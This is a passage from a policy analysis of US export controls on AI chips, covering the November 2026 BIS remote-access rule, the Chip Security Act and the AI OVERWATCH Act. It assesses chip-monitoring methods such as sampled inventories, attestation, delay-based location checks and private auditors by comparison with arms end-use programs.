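Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". An operator that relies on the exemption for commercial recommender systems must file a report with BIS and may provide the computing power only for those systems.

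The rule does not appear to give American officials any new right to enter a data center. They can still request an ordinary end-use check and penalize a refusal through the Unverified List. The new information is in records companies compile about themselves and their customers. A careful exporter may discover a customer's Chinese parent company this way, but an operator that wants to hide one can give false answers.

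### Monthly reports and the Gulf

BIS will also receive monthly reports on some shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies and their subsidiaries in these countries can receive chips without a license only if the seller files these reports. For each transaction, the seller has to list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date.

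The National Law Review's list of required items does not include serial numbers. If the reports show that a data center received 4,000 chips in March, an inspector therefore won't be able to tell from them whether the 4,000 chips in the racks are the same ones. A Golden Sentry inspector could make that check with missiles. BIS could request the serial numbers separately.

Other shipments to the five countries need a license, which gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) some leverage over their governments. In reviewing applications, BIS will consider how effective a country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. BIS also threatens import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the American export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have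 to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shared that information, inspectors would have an independent record to compare with an operator's own figures.

Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. In 2025 the United States licensed large chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department loosened its controls on the UAE in July 2026, opening the way for the Emirati government to get AI chips and other sensitive technology without a license. With preapproval, the United States does most of its checking before the first shipment. No license application will prompt another check, so how much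 it learns afterwards depends on what each entity agreed to in exchange for preapproval.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The November rule may be vulnerable in court. According to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rented computing power. The House of Representatives passed that bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

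BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. In its view, chips were always "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the data center's computing power. It advises companies that understood the rule differently to report themselves. BIS's reading is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice on computing services, and a data center that relied on that advice would have a strong complaint.

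The authority is clearest for new shipments, because BIS has long been able to restrict the export of a good based on its intended use. It is less certain when BIS tells a foreign operator whom it may serve with chips it already owns. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order told agencies to use for AI.)

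### The Chip Security Act

Under the November rule, BIS depends on companies for information about who uses the chips. The Chip Security Act focuses mainly on location. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, it would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad come with a way to track their location or monitor the inventory. As introduced in 2025, the bill would also make exporters tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted or tampered with.

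The wording on inventories would let Commerce accept different methods, such as timed replies from the chips or a list of running chips from the data center's own software. Timed replies can confirm a chip's location without relying on the operator's word, while a list requires more trust in whoever controls the software. The frequency of checks also matters, since daily location checks would reveal a theft much sooner than yearly ones.

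The bill would not give American officials a right to enter data centers. Its supporters want a check that works without a visit, which would help in countries that limit inspections. But if a chip's location signal stopped, BIS could not tell from that alone whether the operator had stolen the chip, unplugged it or thrown it away. Officials would still need to ask, and in some cases to visit.

The duty to report diversion resembles Golden Sentry's requirement that partner forces report lost weapons. But the exporter no longer has the chip and, after several resales, may not know it has been diverted. Location data would make the reports more useful by giving the exporter more than rumors and news stories to base them on.

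### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The second bill, proposed by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would require the government to notify Congress before approving sales of certain AI chips to China, Russia and other "countries of concern". Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) says the procedure was modeled on the review of major foreign arms sales.

The President must notify Congress of arms sales above certain values and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Congress can use this time to pass a joint resolution blocking a sale. This review takes place before delivery, while Section 40A, the law behind Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry, covers monitoring of the weapons afterwards. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the review but not the monitoring, so it would not require anyone to visit a data center or count its chips.

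The bill has expanded since January. The version in the defense bill is meant to block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. It also contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes the additions on overseas data centers to the White House. These provisions could be important if a court decides that BIS lacks the authority for its November rule, because they would provide a separate legal basis for controlling remote access.

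### Into the defense bill

The sponsors attached both bills to the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. A third attached bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. Attaching a proposal to the defense bill is attractive because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

The House approved its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, while the Senate had still not agreed to begin debate. By November the Senate's version included all three chip bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader expected to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep them in the final text. The Trump administration had discussed the bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

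Both parties increased their pressure that month because of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation for possible export violations. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, anonymous sources told Eastland. The bills had changed little in the negotiations.

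Before the 2026 bills could become law, both chambers still had to pass the final package and the President had to sign it. Nvidia had stopped a related bill, the GAIN AI Act, a year earlier. That act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, passed the Senate in October 2025 but was dropped from that year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The 2026 bills had already survived the stage of negotiations at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped, so their prospects were considerably better.

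### Can the chips be tracked safely?

The chip industry's first objection to the Chip Security Act is technical. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) said its members opposed diversion but could not support a blanket requirement for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It warned that rushing into complex and costly security features could undermine trust in American chips.

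Nvidia has also argued that hidden controls would make its products less secure. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers. This is a good argument against letting anyone disable chips remotely, since an attacker who gained that power could shut down a hospital's or bank's computers. It is a weaker argument against location checks, which don't need an off switch. But location checks do need software and secret keys, and a mistake in either could expose information about a customer's data center.

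Nvidia has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. The week Scott approved the bills, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software outside the United States. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. The requirement gives the government access to some location data without a new law.

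Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia is willing to collect location data from cooperative customers, but not that the Chip Security Act would work against smugglers. The software will run at companies that expect to keep doing business with Nvidia, while a shell company that intends to resell its servers in a month has little reason to leave it running. Eastland also doesn't say how well the software resists an operator who wants to falsify a location. The association objected to mechanisms built into the chip, which are harder to develop but might also be harder to remove.

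The bill's supporters cite the scale of the problem. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs all three measures, wants every exported chip to carry a tag that shows where it goes. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Chip Security Act in the House, said in November that it was time to get the bill "across the finish line". BIS has very few officers abroad, which strengthens their case for automated checks. Their case would be stronger still if Commerce first tried the technology on a few thousand exported chips, had engineers try to fake the chips' locations, and published the failure rate.

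### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The economic objection is that foreign customers will avoid chips that the American government can track. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bills with a measure he voted for in 1998. The measure reclassified commercial communications satellites as munitions after reports that American satellite companies may have helped China improve its rockets. It was meant to protect an American advantage, but it gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. They developed satellites without them and advertised these satellites as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the State Department's arms regulations.

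This is a serious precedent because Congress moved commercial satellites into the arms export system. But the 1998 law was much stricter than a tracking requirement. Satellite companies had to get licenses under the same rules as missile manufacturers, and even a small American part could cause trouble for a foreign builder. Under the Chip Security Act, chips would remain dual-use goods that many customers could buy without a license. It is unknown whether buyers would resent a location check as much as a munitions license, and the answer probably depends on how much the check reveals about their business.

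The former congressman also points to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. American export controls probably did help Huawei, since Chinese companies couldn't freely buy the best American chips. But the United States already restricts sales to China, so these shipments are weak evidence that a data center in Brazil or Saudi Arabia would choose Huawei because an Nvidia chip reports its location. Sales outside China would be better evidence.

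The opposite risk is that smuggling continues and Congress responds by banning sales to more countries. Reliable location checks could then help honest buyers prove that they still had their chips. Egypt let American inspectors count its missiles every year and continued to receive American weapons, although it resisted other checks. A data center operator might similarly accept tracking if it got its chips sooner. Neither bill, as Eastland describes them, promises buyers such a reward, though the Data Center Validated End User program did.

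### Congress and the President

The argument over the AI OVERWATCH Act is partly about who should control chip exports. In January 2026, the activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and said it would take that control away from President Trump. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, endorsed a post making a similar complaint. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's lobbying points. He told Sacks that Sacks was free to advise the President to sell H200 chips to China, but that Mast himself advised against it.

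The critics are right that the bill would limit the President's discretion, since that is its purpose. The bill would let Congress block a sale but not approve one that the administration has refused, so Loomer's further warning that a Democratic House under Jeffries could "greenlight" sales to China is mistaken. Jeffries has also supported the restrictions.

The record of arms sales suggests that the review might restrain the President less than either side expects. He can veto a resolution that blocks an arms sale, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with such a resolution, although lawmakers have sometimes persuaded an administration to delay or change a sale before the formal notice. If the review of chip sales works the same way, it may mainly make an administration explain a sale before the chips leave.

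## Which monitoring practices fit accelerators in data centers

The AI OVERWATCH Act would copy the way Congress reviews arms sales, but not the inspections that follow delivery. Whether those inspections would work for AI chips is an open question. Avellar and Grunewald propose ten ways to check exported chips, and they think the government could introduce each within about a year. They drew on nuclear inspections, banking and earlier research on AI governance, not on Blue Lantern or Golden Sentry, so the comparison with the weapons programs is not theirs.

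### Weapons and accelerators compared

Weapons are often scattered, like the Saudi National Guard's night vision devices. Accelerators are more concentrated, because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and one building can hold tens of thousands. An inspector can therefore reach many more chips than weapons in a day. This advantage disappears when chips are in transit, in a warehouse or split among many small sites.

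Armies also use up their weapons, as Ukraine did with its missiles, whereas a data center can keep using the same accelerators until they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. A data center should therefore have few innocent reasons for a missing chip, and a failed chip leaves a repair record and usually the dead chip itself.

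Defense ministries usually hold the weapons, and they will still exist next year and will probably want more American weapons. Private companies hold most accelerators, and some buyers are shell companies that can close as soon as they resell their chips.

Of the ways AI chips differ from weapons, remote access is the hardest for Golden Sentry's methods to handle, because the holder of a weapon is normally also its user.

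Many accelerators can prove their identity electronically, which is a clear advantage for an inspector. Anyone could copy a missile's serial number onto another missile, but a modern accelerator contains a secret key that copying a sticker doesn't reproduce. In a process called attestation, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

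The table applies these differences to seven practices from the weapons programs.

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiers by sensitivity | With changes | Sort sites and customers, not items |
| Visits before a license | Yes | Sellers would have to check buyers who need no license |
| Access agreed before sale | With changes | Both the operator and the host government must agree |
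| Serial-number inventory | With changes | Check a random sample and confirm identities electronically |
| Seals | Not for running chips | Seal crates during shipping and storage |
| Site security assessment | With changes | Look at logins and outgoing equipment more than fences |
| Self-reporting | With changes | Add signed replies from the chips and outside recounts |

### Two tiers, but for sites

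Golden Sentry's tiers depend on the type of weapon, which makes sense for a Stinger because a single missile is dangerous. But nobody can train a large AI model on one accelerator. The risk from accelerators depends mostly on how many a customer can use together, so the same type of chip could belong in the lower tier at a small hospital and in the upper tier at a site with 35,000 of them.

A chip program should set the level of monitoring for each site by its size, location, ownership and customers. It should also visit some small sites at random, since smugglers would otherwise use them to avoid inspection. Even the lowest level of monitoring could be stronger than Golden Sentry's routine monitoring, because software can report on every running chip every day.

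Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar arrangement. Timed replies from the chips would give the first warning of a problem, and occasional video checks would follow. Inspectors would visit only high-risk sites and those where something looked wrong. The table gives the ratings for all ten methods.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Companies can forge documents |
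| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Costly, and an operator can stage equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Synthetic video |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a chip registry and trained embassy staff |
| Delay-based location verification | High | Not invasive | Works only once chips are running and online |
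| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Depends on ownership data; works only before the sale |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Exporters may not report the customers concerned |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Not invasive | A front company can look plausible |
| Auditing computing power given to customers | Medium | Relatively invasive | Customers can divide work among providers |

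A "high" rating means state-linked groups, companies that buy through intermediaries, and smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated actor has a way around it. By these definitions, delay-based verification arguably deserves only a medium rating, since Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge a capable operator could distort the timing. Their high rating for on-site inspection is also generous, because they cite the alleged Super Micro scheme as an example of how to fool inspectors.

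Video is a reasonable compromise where visits are too expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already monitors nuclear material with cameras in containers designed to reveal tampering. In a data center, fixed cameras could film the racks and one another, so that anyone who tampered with one camera would appear on another. Without fixed cameras, an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gave directions. Asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack would make it harder to substitute prerecorded or computer-generated video.

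### Visits and promises before the sale

Blue Lantern's pre-license checks are the easiest practice to transfer. The Commerce Department already has the same kind of check but rarely uses it. An official who visits a proposed data center can find out whether the building exists, who controls it, and whether it has enough power and cooling for the chips on order. Checking power and cooling could expose a false order without a chip count, because a small office can't house 35,000 accelerators.

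Many buyers need no license, so the seller would have to check them. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to collect the names of the buyer's owners and executives, the addresses of its facilities and the intended use, then screen this information against government lists. Commercial software can trace links between companies much faster than a person, but it will miss an owner who isn't in its database. Unlike an embassy officer, the exporter also has a financial interest in approving the buyer.

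Besides visiting before the sale, the government or the seller needs the right to visit again after delivery. A data center may still be under construction when the operator orders its chips, and an honest buyer may later resell them.

BIS could secure the right to inspect in advance, as Golden Sentry does, by making inspection a condition of a license or by waiving the license for buyers who agree to inspection. Nvidia could put a similar condition in its contracts. The company says it will check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A contract condition would give access to Nvidia's employees rather than American officials, but it would cover buyers who need no license.

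The main weakness of any such arrangement is that the host government can refuse access, as Egypt's refusals showed. A data center operator can't promise more than local law allows, so access to the most important sites would need a separate agreement between governments. The United States would have the most leverage to negotiate one while the country was still waiting for its chips.

### Counting starts with a list

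A serial-number inventory requires a list to check the chips against, and BIS has no list like Golden Sentry's. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes that sellers register each chip with BIS under a unique number assigned at the factory. They would also report secondhand sales and lost or destroyed chips, and BIS would check at random whether the registered owners still had their chips.

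Registering chips at the factory would avoid gaps like those in the Defense Department's Stinger records. Only a few companies design advanced accelerators, so the registry could be fairly complete for new chips. Reconstructing the records of chips that resellers have already distributed would be much harder.

An operator's own list is less reliable, because inspectors can confirm everything on it without learning about chips the operator left off. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that international inspections focused on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments later strengthened the system, partly by giving inspectors broader rights to investigate suspicious sites. A chip program would also need tips and intelligence, since smuggled chips are unlikely to be in a declared data center. Epoch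 AI counts allegations of diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, though courts have not tested most of the allegations.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the operator submit its serial numbers, a map of the racks and its shipping records before a visit. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment runs. Serial numbers are quick to read but may be false, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest attestation as a stronger but slower check.

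### How many of 35,000 chips to check

Suppose an operator has declared 35,000 accelerators at one site, with 72 in each of about 486 racks. At one minute per serial number, one person would need nearly 15 working weeks to read them all. Golden Sentry requires a complete count of its sensitive items, but at a data center a random sample can reveal a large loss in much less time.

As in the Ukrainian example, 300 random checks are enough if 1 percent of the items (here 350 chips) are missing from random places. Each chip the inspector looks for has a 99 percent chance of being there, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

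1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent

Inspectors need about the same sample size at a large site as at a smaller one. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, checking 300 would be about as likely to reveal the loss at a site with 350,000 chips as at a smaller site.

The inspector might prefer to choose racks at random, because checking a whole rack is more convenient than hunting for single chips. Suppose that five whole racks are missing. They would have held 360 chips, so the loss is about the same size as before. If the inspector checks 60 random racks, the chance of finding at least one of the missing five is:

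1 − (426/486 × 425/485 × 424/484 × 423/483 × 422/482) ≈ 0.48, or 48 percent

After checking the places of 4,320 chips, the inspector is still more likely than not to miss the loss. The chips in a rack disappeared together, so checking all 72 reveals no more than checking one. A 95 percent chance of detecting the loss would require checking about 219 racks. A sample of 300 chips chosen individually from the full list would detect it more than 95 percent of the time, but those chips would be spread over about 224 racks. The inspector would therefore check far fewer chips but visit about as many racks.

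An inspector could reduce the problem by counting the racks first, since a missing rack leaves a gap that is easy to see. This won't help if the operator has filled the gap with other equipment.

All of these figures depend on three assumptions:

- **The list is complete.** The American office's list in El Salvador left out most of the items it should have covered.
- **The inspector chooses the sample.** If the operator chooses it, or learns the choice early enough to move chips around, the percentages mean nothing.
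- **The identities are genuine.** A replica with a copied serial number would count as present.

The list must also be up to date. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, this operator would replace about 158 chips annually. If the list were a year old, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one mismatch about 74 percent of the time, even without any theft. The inspector would need the repair records to tell a replacement from a theft. The operator should also have to return dead chips or prove their destruction, because it could otherwise easily claim that a chip it had sold had failed. Golden Sentry has a similar rule for sensitive weapons.

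A sample can't show that nothing is missing. If 35 of the 35,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would fail to detect the loss about three times in four. That risk may be acceptable for accelerators, since a few dozen add little to a large training run, but it would not be for Stingers.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could ask owners to send in some chips instead of traveling to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which BIS would pick a serial number from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. The short deadline would make it harder to bring a chip back from another country in time.

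BIS could take a chip away for examination and lend the data center a replacement. Nothing in the weapons programs quite matches this practice, but it suits accelerators because data centers already remove broken chips. The evidence that removal is easy comes from older chips, the A100 and H100. Newer systems that pack 72 chips into a rack may be harder to take apart.

Return requests would work better across a whole country than at one site. Requesting 300 of the 35,000 chips in the example would remove almost twice as many as normally fail in a year. But if BIS requested 300 of all the chips registered in a country such as Malaysia, it would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss if 1 percent were missing. Each data center would give up only a few chips for a few days. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest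 starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Seals and fences

Golden Sentry's seals work because a missile can stay in its container for years. An accelerator is useful only while it is running, and technicians need to reach it when something breaks. In the 35,000-chip example, they would have to open a server about three times a week just to replace failed chips. An American would have to reseal the server each time, or the operator would need a supply of seals, which would defeat the purpose of sealing.

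Seals could still help before installation. Delay-based verification can't find a chip that is switched off in a crate, but sealing the crate and recording the chips' serial numbers would provide evidence until the chips are switched on.

The nearest equivalent for a running chip is a tamper-proof enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes enclosing the accelerator with a secure processor that reports its location. An attempt to open the enclosure or extract the processor's key could destroy the chip. Development might take one to two years, and mass production and retrofitting another year. This is too slow to help with the current generation of chips, and operators would probably object to hardware that could destroy itself during a repair.

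Site security assessments need a different focus for accelerators. Golden Sentry's inspectors examine fences, locks and guards, which protect weapons from outsiders. The adversaries in Avellar and Grunewald's analysis are mostly buyers and intermediaries, and these measures don't stop an owner from selling his own chips. An inspector would learn more by checking the loading dock, the records of equipment leaving the building, and the rules on who can log in. Inspections should still cover physical security, because a thief could sell stolen chips to the same buyers.

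### Reports that come with proof

Self-reporting, which helped reduce Ukraine's backlog, would be even easier for a data center, because its computers can list their own chips. But a dishonest operator could falsify the list. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export audits, likewise points out that a company that intends to divert goods won't admit it in an end-use certificate or letter of assurance.

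Attestation gives BIS a way to test parts of the report. An operator could copy serial numbers from an old list, but attestation requires the chip to sign a new random number each time. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines reporting with attestation. A program on each server sends an inventory and health data to Nvidia, and attestation confirms that a chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. Nvidia first offered the software as an optional service in December 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News.

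Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Operators can still list Hopper chips, but inspectors would have to rely on labels or another technique to verify them.

Attestation also assumes that the key has stayed inside the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its security system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which a chip's owner always has. If an owner extracted the key, another device could respond in the chip's place. Extracting it would require specialized laboratory equipment, so this attack is more plausible for a state than for an ordinary smuggler.

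Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of a chip race one another and records the order in which they finish, which varies from chip to chip. In tests on 24 rented H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time. This is promising but falls far short of showing that the method can distinguish among a million chips. They also haven't established whether the pattern stays the same through years of use, transport and changes in temperature.

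### Timing a chip's reply

Attestation shows which chip is answering but not where it is. Delay-based location verification adds a clock. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, or two-thirds of the speed of light. Half the time is for the return journey, so the greatest possible distance is:

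distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. If several servers make the same measurement, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap.

Timing a chip's replies to a server can show that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light, but it can't show that the chip is far away, because traffic or a deliberate delay can also slow a reply. Regulators therefore need servers close to the approved locations. If a chip approved for Malaysia is supposed to answer a server there within 5 milliseconds and takes 40, the delay doesn't establish where the chip is, but it gives BIS a reason to ask questions.

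Accuracy depends heavily on the number of landmark servers nearby. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the principle on rented machines. With 30 landmarks, they could not confirm that one machine was in Sofia, because the measurements also fitted Reykjavik. With about 170 landmarks around the world, they placed a machine with a B200 chip within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They could place another machine only within 270 kilometers, because the nearest landmark was farther away. One landmark had a wrong address in the public records and gave a physically impossible result, so the landmarks need checking too.

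These results are encouraging for export controls, because enforcing them mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in. But nobody in the experiment was trying to cheat, and the researchers timed the machine's network connection rather than a reply from the chip. A regulator would also need a secure way to link the chip to the machine, or a machine in an approved country could answer for a chip somewhere else.

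Fingerprints can't yet replace keys for measuring a chip's distance. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. If that time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be uncertain by about 2,900 kilometers. Signing with a key is much faster, but the owner might be able to extract the key. Until researchers make fingerprinting faster or its running time more consistent, regulators will have to choose between precise timing and better protection against a determined owner.

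Estimates of the cost of location verification vary but are low compared with the value of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They cite *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works. Its summary gives a much lower figure of under $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. The paper also advises against relying on GPS alone, which is more precise but cheap to fake.

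According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), location signals were also the cheapest option in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The Chip Security Act would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

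### Who is using the chips

An inspector could find all 35,000 chips in the right racks, confirm each chip's identity and time its replies without learning who had been using them. Remote customers use the chips over the network, which changes neither the chips nor their location.

To check use, an inspector would need records from the operator about its customers:

- **Identity:** each customer's legal name, owners and ultimate parent company.
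- **Contracts:** what the customer rented, and whether it can pass the computing power on to others.
- **Allocation logs:** which chips each customer could use, and when.
- **Billing and power data:** independent figures for comparison with the logs.

In the compute provisioning audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the operator would use such records to calculate how much computing each customer did:

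total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

For example, a customer who rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days and achieved 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 10²⁴ operations. An auditor could compare this figure with the bills, then do a similar calculation for the whole building. Its 35,000 chips could run for 25.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator's bills account for 18 million, the auditor should ask whether the other 7.2 million were idle time, maintenance, the operator's own work or an undeclared customer.

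A monthly total isn't enough for the November 2026 rule, because that rule measures how much processing capacity restricted customers can access at once. If a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s for one week, its average over the month is about 467 chips, which is below the threshold of roughly 760 even though the company exceeded it that week. BIS would need to see the allocation logs to notice this.

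Customers could also rent from several providers, and each provider would see only part of their activity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This is sensible for large training runs, but some dangerous uses may need relatively little computing power, so even complete records of how much each customer used could miss them.

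The amount of computing a customer uses also doesn't reveal its purpose. Comparing the customer's stated use with its line of business might expose a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips, but a front company could state a more plausible use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses stronger options for future treaties. Chips could keep confidential records of their work, or separate devices could monitor the traffic between chips and the power they draw. Inspectors could then test whether a declared job accounted for the computing. Many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers requires no new hardware. Data center staff may know that a customer isn't who it claims to be, but one of them has to be willing to report it.

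Operators will resist sharing some of this information because it reveals their customers' business plans. A sensible limit would be to collect names and quantities routinely and ask about the work itself only for a specific reason.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

Golden Sentry relies on government inspectors, but BIS has few officers abroad. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, therefore proposes private inspectors. For certain exports, the importer would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, which could be an accounting firm, an inspection company or a new specialist business. BIS would approve the auditor's inspection plan and could penalize the auditor for not following it.

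Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, provided auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. Grunewald regards this cost as an upper bound because competing auditors should find cheaper methods.

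That works out to 840 inspections a year at about $3,000 each, a price that seems low for skilled staff who have to travel, open servers and write reports. But even at $30,000 an inspection, the cost would be only 0.05 percent of the price of the chips. The detection rate is more doubtful, because it presumably assumes that auditors would notice a missing chip once they reached the right site. But a sample of 300 chips would usually miss a loss of 35 among 35,000.

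The same arithmetic weakens the claim that only private companies could do the work. At the fiscal 2025 pace of about 135 checks per officer, six more officers could do roughly 840 inspections. Data center visits might take longer than the average check, and the number of inspections would grow with the number of chips. Monitoring ten million chips would take about 62 officers at the same pace, and Congress would have to fund them. Private auditors have a stronger advantage at that scale, because importers would pay for them and their numbers could grow with the market.

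Auditors might also have the technical knowledge that many Commerce agents lacked, according to GAO's 2004 review. A host government may accept a commercial inspection company more readily than an American official, particularly if the company already works in the country.

The main objection is that the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. An auditor who reports a missing rack may lose that client and scare off others. The threat of losing accreditation can counter this pressure, but only if BIS has a good chance of discovering a false report. Government inspectors can be careless too, as the copied checklists in Chile showed.

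BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself while still charging the importer. Its officers could also repeat some inspections without warning. Repeating 5 percent of the 840 visits would mean 42 repeat visits a year, and an auditor who invented 20 reports would have about a 64 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. Government inspectors should also handle cases that could lead to prosecution and those that began with secret intelligence, which BIS may be unable to share with a private firm.

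Nvidia's own checks are less independent than an outside auditor's. The company knows its equipment best and can refuse future sales, but if it finds that chips were diverted, it could lose a customer and draw attention to its earlier decisions.

Private auditors would also create work for BIS. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three employees could set up the program in two to five months and that running it would take six to 14 employees. They would have to read the auditors' reports and act on them promptly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS often failed to do this with its own checks in China and Hong Kong. If BIS took months to open a case after an auditor reported a missing rack, the chips could already be in another country.
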